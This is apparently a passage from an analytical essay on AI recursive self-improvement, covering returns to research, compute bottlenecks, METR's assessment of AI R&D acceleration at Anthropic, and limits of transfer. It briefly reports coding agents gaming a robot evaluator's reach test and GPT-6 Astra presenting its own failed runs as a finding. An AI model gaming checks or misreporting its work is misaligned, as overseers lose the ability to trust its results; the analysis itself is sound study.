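Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but they are not fully independent. Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4 for AI software, after raising the measured values to allow for new abilities and for improvements that multiply each other. Their report relies heavily on Epoch AI's numbers, as does the one by Davidson and Houlden, who say they don't put much faith in their specific figures. Several of the estimates also measure something slightly different from what the model uses. The image-recognition figures measure the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures the amount of data needed, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one.

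The measures of effort are weak too. Language models use ideas that came from image recognition, so counting only papers about language misses some of the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic research, which has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, could raise the estimate of r. Leaving out the growth in computing power could make the estimate too high. Chips improved throughout the period, and if they helped researchers find better software, some of the progress credited to researchers was due to better chips.

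For comparison, economists have estimated an r of about 0.32 for the whole US economy, and Epoch AI's repeat of that calculation gave 0.25. Returns to software research do seem unusually high, but r for software could be several times the economy's and still be below 1.

### Two re-estimates from 2026

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that the simple model combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. In the simple model, enough first-year computer-science students could replace Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, so in Tadepalli's version, running more copies of an AI doesn't make up for its inability to do some tasks.

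Acceleration then needs returns above 1 on both measures. Tadepalli puts the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at only 1.07. The efficiency figure is the yearly growth rate of efficiency (0.92) divided by that of research staff (0.86), both in natural logarithms, where 0.69 is a doubling. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli points out that this shouldn't be read as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the ranges are judgements about a few noisy sources. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

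The estimate of 1.07 also depends on counting only people as research effort. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power at OpenAI grew by 1.3 a year on the same scale, and that it accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If computing power is included and weighted by that share, research inputs grew by about 1.15 a year, and the return on efficiency falls to 0.8, which is below the threshold.

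Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, restate the condition in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point. They assume that software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which makes the return to research 1. They find that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective computing power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

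Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they spread the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff over those points. Reaching the threshold would take about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only the staff, not the whole research effort. If people contribute a third of that effort, the gain falls to about 3% per point. However, the 9% and 3% figures are both averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

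### The work that stays slow

These models usually treat research as one activity, but AI speeds up some parts of it much more than others. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does 80 hours of a 100-hour project ten times as fast, those 80 hours shrink to 8. The other 20 hours don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the remaining 20 hours would limit the speedup to five times.

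The same arithmetic applies to what AI discovers. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the software until little is left to improve there. If two steps in training each use half the computing power and AI cuts one of them to a tenth of what it used, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further work on that step can never raise the total gain above twofold. Some steps also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. On a chart, a growth spurt could look like the start of explosive growth.

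The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. Kwa suggested in July 2026 that the mix can change, because with a fixed mix the output of code at Anthropic could hardly have risen eightfold. Even if code could substitute poorly for other work (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), that rise would require engineers to write 23 times as much code per hour while spending only 17% of their time on it. Kwa considers this unlikely. It seems more plausible that researchers are using the extra code in place of some other work.

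Another reply to the formula is that the slow share shrinks as AI improves. Tadepalli estimates how quickly it shrinks, using METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. If research tasks vary in length the way METR's test tasks do, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. In the next table, people start out doing 20% of the work, and AI remains ten times as fast on the rest.

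| Doublings of task length | Work left to people | Speed-up | Limit if AI's part were instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 8% | 5.8 times | 12.5 times |
| 2 | 3.2% | 7.8 times | 31 times |

The limit rises quickly, but the actual speed-up approaches ten because AI's own speed has become the constraint. Tadepalli's condition has two parts because automating more tasks removes the human bottleneck, but only greater efficiency adds AI labour to do those tasks.

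The 60% figure relies on the strong assumption that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. METR's measure also counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time, which isn't reliable enough for a laboratory to hand the task over completely. Some decisions, such as whether to abandon a line of research, take a person very little time but are still hard to automate. If the last few per cent of the work consists mostly of such decisions, the human share could stop shrinking while it is still large enough to matter.

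### Can more thinking replace more chips?

Even fully automated researchers would have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Eth and Davidson consider this one of the two main obstacles to an explosion driven by software alone; the other is the time it takes to train each new model. The dispute is about how far extra thinking can make up for a fixed number of experiments.

Ho and Whitfill start with a middle case, in which computing power contributes two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third:

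research effort = (computing power)^(2/3) × (labour)^(1/3)

Doubling the labour without adding chips then raises research effort by only 26%. The value of r that matters for acceleration is a third of the measured one, which lowers the 1.89 for language models to 0.63 and puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. The same formula applies to the gains in coding. The 2.5-fold gain in researchers' own output that Kwa estimates would make research as a whole only about 1.4 times as fast if the chips stayed the same.

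Whether this case is too gloomy or too hopeful depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If it is above 1, enough labour can replace computing power, and the simple condition r > 1 applies again. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits progress, however much labour is added. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, so the more easily a company could substitute one for the other, the more it should have shifted its spending towards computing power.

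The estimated elasticity depended on how computing power was measured. It was 2.58 for raw computing power, which means labour and chips could easily replace each other. When the measure was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is effectively zero, so neither could replace the other. The estimates differ because the largest models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive even as each unit of computing power became cheaper.

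The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing that year for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but it probably changed, because the largest models grew enormously over the decade.

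*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) shows how much depends on the exact value. The table gives the fastest possible progress, compared with today's, if the supply of AI researchers were unlimited but the number of chips stayed the same. It assumes that labour and chips matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of progress |
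|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI has used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing to illustrate how a shortage of chips could stop an explosion early. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Economists measured the lower values in settings where the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by factors of thousands. The number of workers in those studies also grew, but the workers didn't get smarter. A better researcher can choose more informative experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. For instance, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

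More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that more efficient software doesn't increase their number because the largest models grow too. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen sharply over ten years, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. This is a good argument that the number of large experiments doesn't strictly limit progress, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if chips stopped improving, because the total computing power available for research of all sizes rose enormously over the same ten years.

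A commenter on Davidson's post objects to the way both sides use the table. The commenter imagines a company with today's chips and a single slow employee called Bob. The same formula would predict that billions of brilliant researchers could make this company only a few times faster, yet real companies are already far more than a few times faster than Bob. The ceiling depends on whether labour or computing power is scarcer at the start, and the table assumes that they are balanced. If AI companies are currently short of good researchers, automation could bring a large gain before chips become a constraint, but it would bring much less if they are already short of chips.

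Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks, where an explosion means a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. Such a wide range seems reasonable when the main parameter is unknown.

The benefit of better algorithms may depend on having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues draw on research by Gundlach and others, who found that many improvements help mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would soon have better algorithms than it could use, and its models would stop improving until it bought more chips.

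In practice, AI companies keep buying chips, and better AI brings in money to buy more. This adds another loop to the one that runs through software. It could sustain an acceleration even if r for software alone is below 1, but its speed would be limited by how fast factories and power stations can be built.

Ho and Whitfill think researchers would learn little from further analysis of historical data and more from experiments. An AI company could randomly choose some of its research teams to receive several times as much computing power as the others, then compare how much each team improves the software. It could also test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. The second experiment requires a full-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford.

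## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

An AI laboratory is the largest self-improvement loop now running. At Anthropic, each version of Claude helps staff write the code and run the experiments that produce the next version, while people still choose the goals and judge the results. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in late November 2026 that AI can't yet build its own successor without people but may soon be able to, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026). A loop that includes people can still accelerate, and in the autumn of 2026 METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out whether this one is accelerating.

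### What would count as evidence

To establish that the loop is accelerating, researchers have to show that models have been improving faster than they used to, for long enough that one unusual release can't explain it. They also have to show that AI is the reason, rather than extra chips, extra staff or a good idea that people had by themselves. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes a threshold of this kind in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's work is a plausible cause.

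The eightfold and 45-fold rises in code can't establish either point, because code is an input to research, not a measure of how good the models are. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so staff have no obvious reason to write more than they need. But much of what agents write is still unusable. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

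Staff surveys ask a more relevant question, but the answers are unreliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". EconoTimes reports in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) that by October, some staff were estimating a 12-fold speed-up in informal polls on the company's Slack. METR gave these polls little weight because the staff had not thought about their answers for long.

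People may also mean different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one strict reading, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to trade it for staff who work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. By that standard, someone who writes four times as much code but thinks no faster is well short of four times as productive.

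### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the models' progress directly. METR staff, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models.

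METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing the index's rise since October 2025 with its rise before then. The table shows the estimates from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, central estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
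| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. The confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores but not for uncertainty about which method of analysis to use. The choice of method matters more at the low end, because 1.1 times the earlier pace would hardly be an acceleration.

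METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's.

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, because the index consists of tests with clear answers. METR is uncertain how these scores relate to wider usefulness. The models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the tests, which could hide part of an acceleration.

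### Where the 80% comes from

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it thinks factors other than AI helped start it in late 2025. For the rest of its judgement, METR relied on interviews and internal data, much of it now redacted. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and METR says it had no decisive evidence.

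An acceleration that training compute doesn't explain could still have other causes, such as people discovering a better method, as happened in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures when companies released the first reasoning models that year. The best models that spring could manage only tasks of a few minutes, so AI can't have done much of the research that led to the acceleration.

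AI today contributes mostly by helping people. METR found that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the parts of model training that matter most. Researchers had seen "signs of life", however, which suggested that this could change soon.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also says much of the hidden evidence had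 several plausible interpretations.

The redactions matter most for the finding on bottlenecks. METR saw nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But Anthropic removed the analysis of whether a shortage of chips, slow experiments or human review will hold back the loop, which anyone forecasting 2027 needs.

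METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

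Anthropic said in August that its research was not yet going twice as fast, but it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, according to Benzinga (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

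### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that AI labour speeds up only the search for better methods, not the growth in training compute, and that this search also depends on experiments.

Suppose that better methods supplied half of the earlier progress, and that labour and experiments matter equally in finding them. If AI multiplies the researchers' labour by L, the pace of progress becomes

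½ + ½ × √L.

Doubling the pace then takes L = 9. In the table's last column, labour counts for only a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's middle case, so a cube root replaces the square root.

| Labour multiplied by | Where the figure comes from | Pace if labour counts for half | Pace if labour counts for a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate, July | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
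| 4 | Median of Anthropic's staff survey, March | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 9 | Needed to double the pace in the third column | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 | Highest answers in the Slack polls, October | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |

Cotra raises the necessary figure to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. A tenfold speed-up would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Cotra notes that the staff's own 12-fold estimate is surprisingly close. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but every row of the table is compatible with part of METR's range, so the surveys can't narrow that range.

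### The work that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work. Anthropic's own models rated who had led it, so the rating again came from the same family of models that did the work, and the figure would be inflated if they overrated Claude's contribution. That bias alone wouldn't produce such a large rise unless it had also grown over the six months.

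AI can't double the pace of the work just by leading a quarter of it. Even if AI did that quarter instantly and everything else stayed the same, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Most of the acceleration that METR measured would have to come from AI helping with work that people lead, or from research that people wouldn't otherwise have done.

The rise is steep, but any extrapolation depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Claude would lead 90% of the work around the end of 2027 if its share followed a straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August, or by about February 2027 if it followed an S-curve through the same two points. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research in mid-2027, and thinks almost full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

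### Why task length is harder to use than it was

Models have nearly outgrown METR's best-known measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time, which would otherwise be a useful independent check. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. If task length doubles every four months, that gap equals about 15 months of progress, so the measure can't show whether progress sped up in a particular quarter. METR's suite has few very long tasks, and for many of them METR had to guess how long a person would take.

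The trend is more reliable than any single model's figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, recalculated the results after allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths, however, rose by 28–47% when the analysis counted people's failed attempts, and a consistent error as large as the normal difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are.

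Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how much harder tasks get for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the 2 to 30 minute range between early 2024 and early 2025, so part of their rapid rise on this measure may reflect its uneven scale rather than greater ability. This can't explain gains since October 2025, because the best models were already well past 30 minutes by then.

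*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, describes METR's attempt to extend the measure by adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of building AI, so this is direct evidence that models can't yet do some of the work in a self-improvement loop.

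*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. Even a perfect measurement of task length would not answer these questions.

### How forecasters responded

METR's assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In a model from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November was below 4%, even with the most aggressive settings.

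*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the assessment, concludes that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's two figures imply about the same speedup, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The update then estimates when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than trade it for the best human team in the world.

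| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Group's full model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments), extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's speed-up of research per index point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on automated research, extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff's reported speed-ups, extended | Mid-2028 |

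All the authors now expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The methods in the table aren't independent, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to correct and AI's share is still 80%, AI has sped up progress by about 1.3 times, which is the top of Greenblatt's earlier range and would hardly have been surprising. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste also assumes that skill at choosing experiments improves as fast as scores on well-specified tests, and METR's failed evaluation designs are a reason to doubt that.

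### The sceptics' reading

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues against treating these numbers as the start of an intelligence explosion. Companies train models by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, and the benchmarks consist of the same kind of problem. The rapid gains on these benchmarks are real, but they don't show that models are improving at the other things exponential self-improvement would require. METR's own caution about well-specified tasks supports this argument.

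Salvaggio also questions the "self" in self-improvement. Each automated step replaces human judgement with some signal, such as a test result, but people decide which signals to use and where. Calling this self-improvement hides those decisions. The criticism of the term is fair, but it isn't evidence against the acceleration, since a company of people and machines can get faster regardless of what the process is called.

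Salvaggio also objects that the results of a closed loop would eventually degrade, because many copies of one model would choose similar tasks and build on each other's output. Anthropic's loop isn't closed, because its researchers keep bringing in new directions, but the risk would grow as Claude leads more of the work.

Some doubts concern the index itself. Anthropic chose its tests, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the company may optimise its models for them more heavily than for outside benchmarks. METR says its estimate could be too high because of overfitting to benchmarks, or because Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in the earlier period, which makes the later pace look faster by comparison. But METR also lists reasons why the true figure could be higher, such as automation being closer than it appears.

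### A jump or an acceleration?

One could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz says this argument fails once the internal models are included, because they are also well above the old trend. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

The size of the jump leads to the same conclusion. Todd's comparison put Mythos Preview's gain at about six months of progress in two months, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts it at more than eight. Even the larger estimate is only about six months more than expected. If the rest of the year had followed the old trend, the company would have made about 18 months of progress in 12, or 1.5 times the earlier pace. Reaching 1.9 times the earlier pace requires almost 11 extra months, so Mythos Preview accounts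 for only a little over half of the excess.

The published data, which come from one company and cover well-specified tasks, therefore fit an acceleration better than a jump. They don't show whether the pace is still rising, as it would have to in an intelligence explosion. A one-time doubling of the pace would produce much the same scores over a single year, and the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is well within the margin of error.

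The next year of data may not settle this, because Anthropic has chosen to slow down. According to 凤凰网, it postponed its next large training run from November to January and moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If the index rises more slowly in 2027, researchers will have to separate the effects of these decisions from any slowdown in the loop. The waiting period could help if Anthropic recorded how much its researchers achieved just before and just after they gained access to each new model.

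## Why transfer to open-ended tasks has not been shown

Self-improvement loops have produced clear gains in coding, mathematics and other work that a program can score. The research agent AIDE² improved at weather forecasting, which it had not practised, but that task also had an exact score. Claims about general AI capability depend on these gains carrying over to open-ended tasks, such as planning a research programme.

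### What would count as stable transfer

Suppose a coding agent spends ten rounds improving itself by fixing bugs, and its developer says it has also become better at planning research. To support the claim, the developer would have to show four things:

1. The gain appears on a kind of task outside the loop. Fixing bugs in another programming language wouldn't count.
2. Graders who had no part in the loop find the gain without knowing which version of the agent did the work.
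3. The gain appears again when the developer repeats the whole loop from the start.
4. The gain lasts. An agent that plans better after round five but not after round ten has lost what it learned.

The developer would also need a comparison agent that received the same computing power without the loop. Otherwise the gain might come from a newer model or more computing power. A claim of recursion would also require a swap test, but *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) finds few systems that change their own improvement process.

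To test for stable transfer, a developer could run the loop five times and collect 50 research plans from the agent at the beginning, middle and end of each run. If each of the 750 plans took two hours to grade, the grading would take 1,500 hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced researchers $150 an hour, and at that rate the grading would cost $225,000. A large AI company could easily pay this, so the lack of such a test isn't evidence that an agent would fail it.

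### Work with no test to run

Having experts grade a final test is practical, but a self-improvement loop needs a score after every attempt. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, five agents typically tested about 150 ways of training a small model within 48 hours, because each training run took only about half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that some serious faults may appear only when a model has worked for days. If each test took five days, the same five agents would need 150 days to run 150 tests. A research direction can take years to succeed or fail, and by then it is hard to tell which decision was responsible.

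Developers can get around this by choosing professional work with a checkable result, as ByteDance did for the finance and law tasks in EdgeBench. But agents do much worse when the work must be complete and correct. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solves 3% of a set of 91 tasks. On 31 of them, no model scores above 50%. Weaker models overlook files or produce unusable results, while stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that only someone who combined several sources would notice. A quick automatic check would probably miss the same details, so a loop that relied on one would keep the flawed work.

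### Does practice add abilities?

Even with good feedback, a model may only become more reliable at what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more when each had many attempts. The trained models' solutions were already among those the original models sometimes produced, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training continued.

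An invented example shows how both results can hold. A model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the rest. Training raises the success rate to 80% on 40 of those 60 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the expected number solved rises from 3 to 32. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solves about 58 and the trained model solves 40.

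Yue and colleagues found similar results with six popular training algorithms. Models did gain new ways of reasoning when they learned from a stronger model's answers, but the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from.

The main objection is that the result depends on how training is arranged. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, can take a model beyond its original abilities. This is plausible because a model that first masters an easier version of a problem may start to solve the harder one occasionally, and training can then make those successes more frequent. Cheng and colleagues also found possibly new strategies after training, which fits this view.

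This dispute is about problems whose answers a program can check. If Yue and colleagues are right, practice on code makes a model more reliable at code, but there is little reason to expect it to improve the model's judgement about research. Even if their critics are right, a developer would still need a curriculum that leads from checkable problems to open-ended ones. It isn't obvious what an easy version of choosing a research direction would be, or who would check the answers.

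Gains spread unequally even between fields that both have automatic checks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks. It scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### A robot that kept improving but never finished the job

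A loop can also improve parts of a task without ever completing it. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), coding agents worked to improve the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The robot had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps. After each round, the agents studied the failures and wrote new skills or installed outside models. A code change normally had to fix a recorded failure and then work in new scenes and on a task the agents never saw. People could repair the testing harness but not write any of the robot's skills.

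Changes kept passing these tests, but the robot never completed the fridge task. In the last 20 rounds, it still failed at the same two points: finding the top shelf and grasping.

This is largely because improving one step helps only when the robot also completes all the others. If a job has five steps and the robot succeeds at each half the time, it finishes about 3% of its jobs. Raising its success rate on the third step from 50% to 90% brings that to less than 6%. The loop also gets little data on later steps. With every step at 50%, the robot would reach the third step about five times in 20 trials and the fifth about once.

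More than half of the robot's attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step, perception, and almost all of the accepted changes were to that step. An improved grasping skill outperformed the old one in new scenes, including one from the task the agents never saw. But the robot did not succeed at any task in the next five rounds.

Some problems needed a fix that the agents could not make. The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which one was on top. The agents tried to compensate by adding geometric rules, until one skill had about 3,000 lines of code and 33 adjustable thresholds. Wang then showed four recorded views to a small vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, and it found the top shelf in all four. The agents were built on a model that could see images of each failure, but they could pass on what they saw only by writing code.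 They began adding vision-language models after a person suggested it, but the robot's software never used them.

Wang gives three conditions for local gains to add up. The agents must identify the real cause of a failure, be able to change it, and have a test that shows whether the change helped. One early problem met all three. The mustard and mayonnaise started out of the robot's sight, and the agents made no progress while the evaluator attributed the failure to other causes. After people corrected the evaluator, the agents requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it, and built a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot was searching for objects it couldn't see.

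People had to do a lot of work to keep the tests valid, making 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every change the loop accepted. For much of the run, the evaluator counted anything inside a sphere around the robot's arm as reachable. The agents learned to park the robot with its target exactly on the edge of the sphere, and its grasps then failed.

This was a single run in one simulated kitchen with no comparison group, and Wang changed the agents' model or its reasoning setting twice during the run, so the study can't show how common these problems are. But the fridge task was easier to judge than open-ended work, because the simulator could check whether the jars had reached the shelf. A team without a final check like that might not notice that its changes were no longer improving the overall result.

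### Judgement in real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

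The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

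The November trial had a similar outcome. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. However, two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

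These results show a real weakness, but "none on any task" overstates it. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models pass, the remaining tasks will always be ones that no model has passed. The best average also rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, which would be rapid progress if the two trials used comparable tasks and grading.

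Epoch AI has also tested directly whether AI can automate AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

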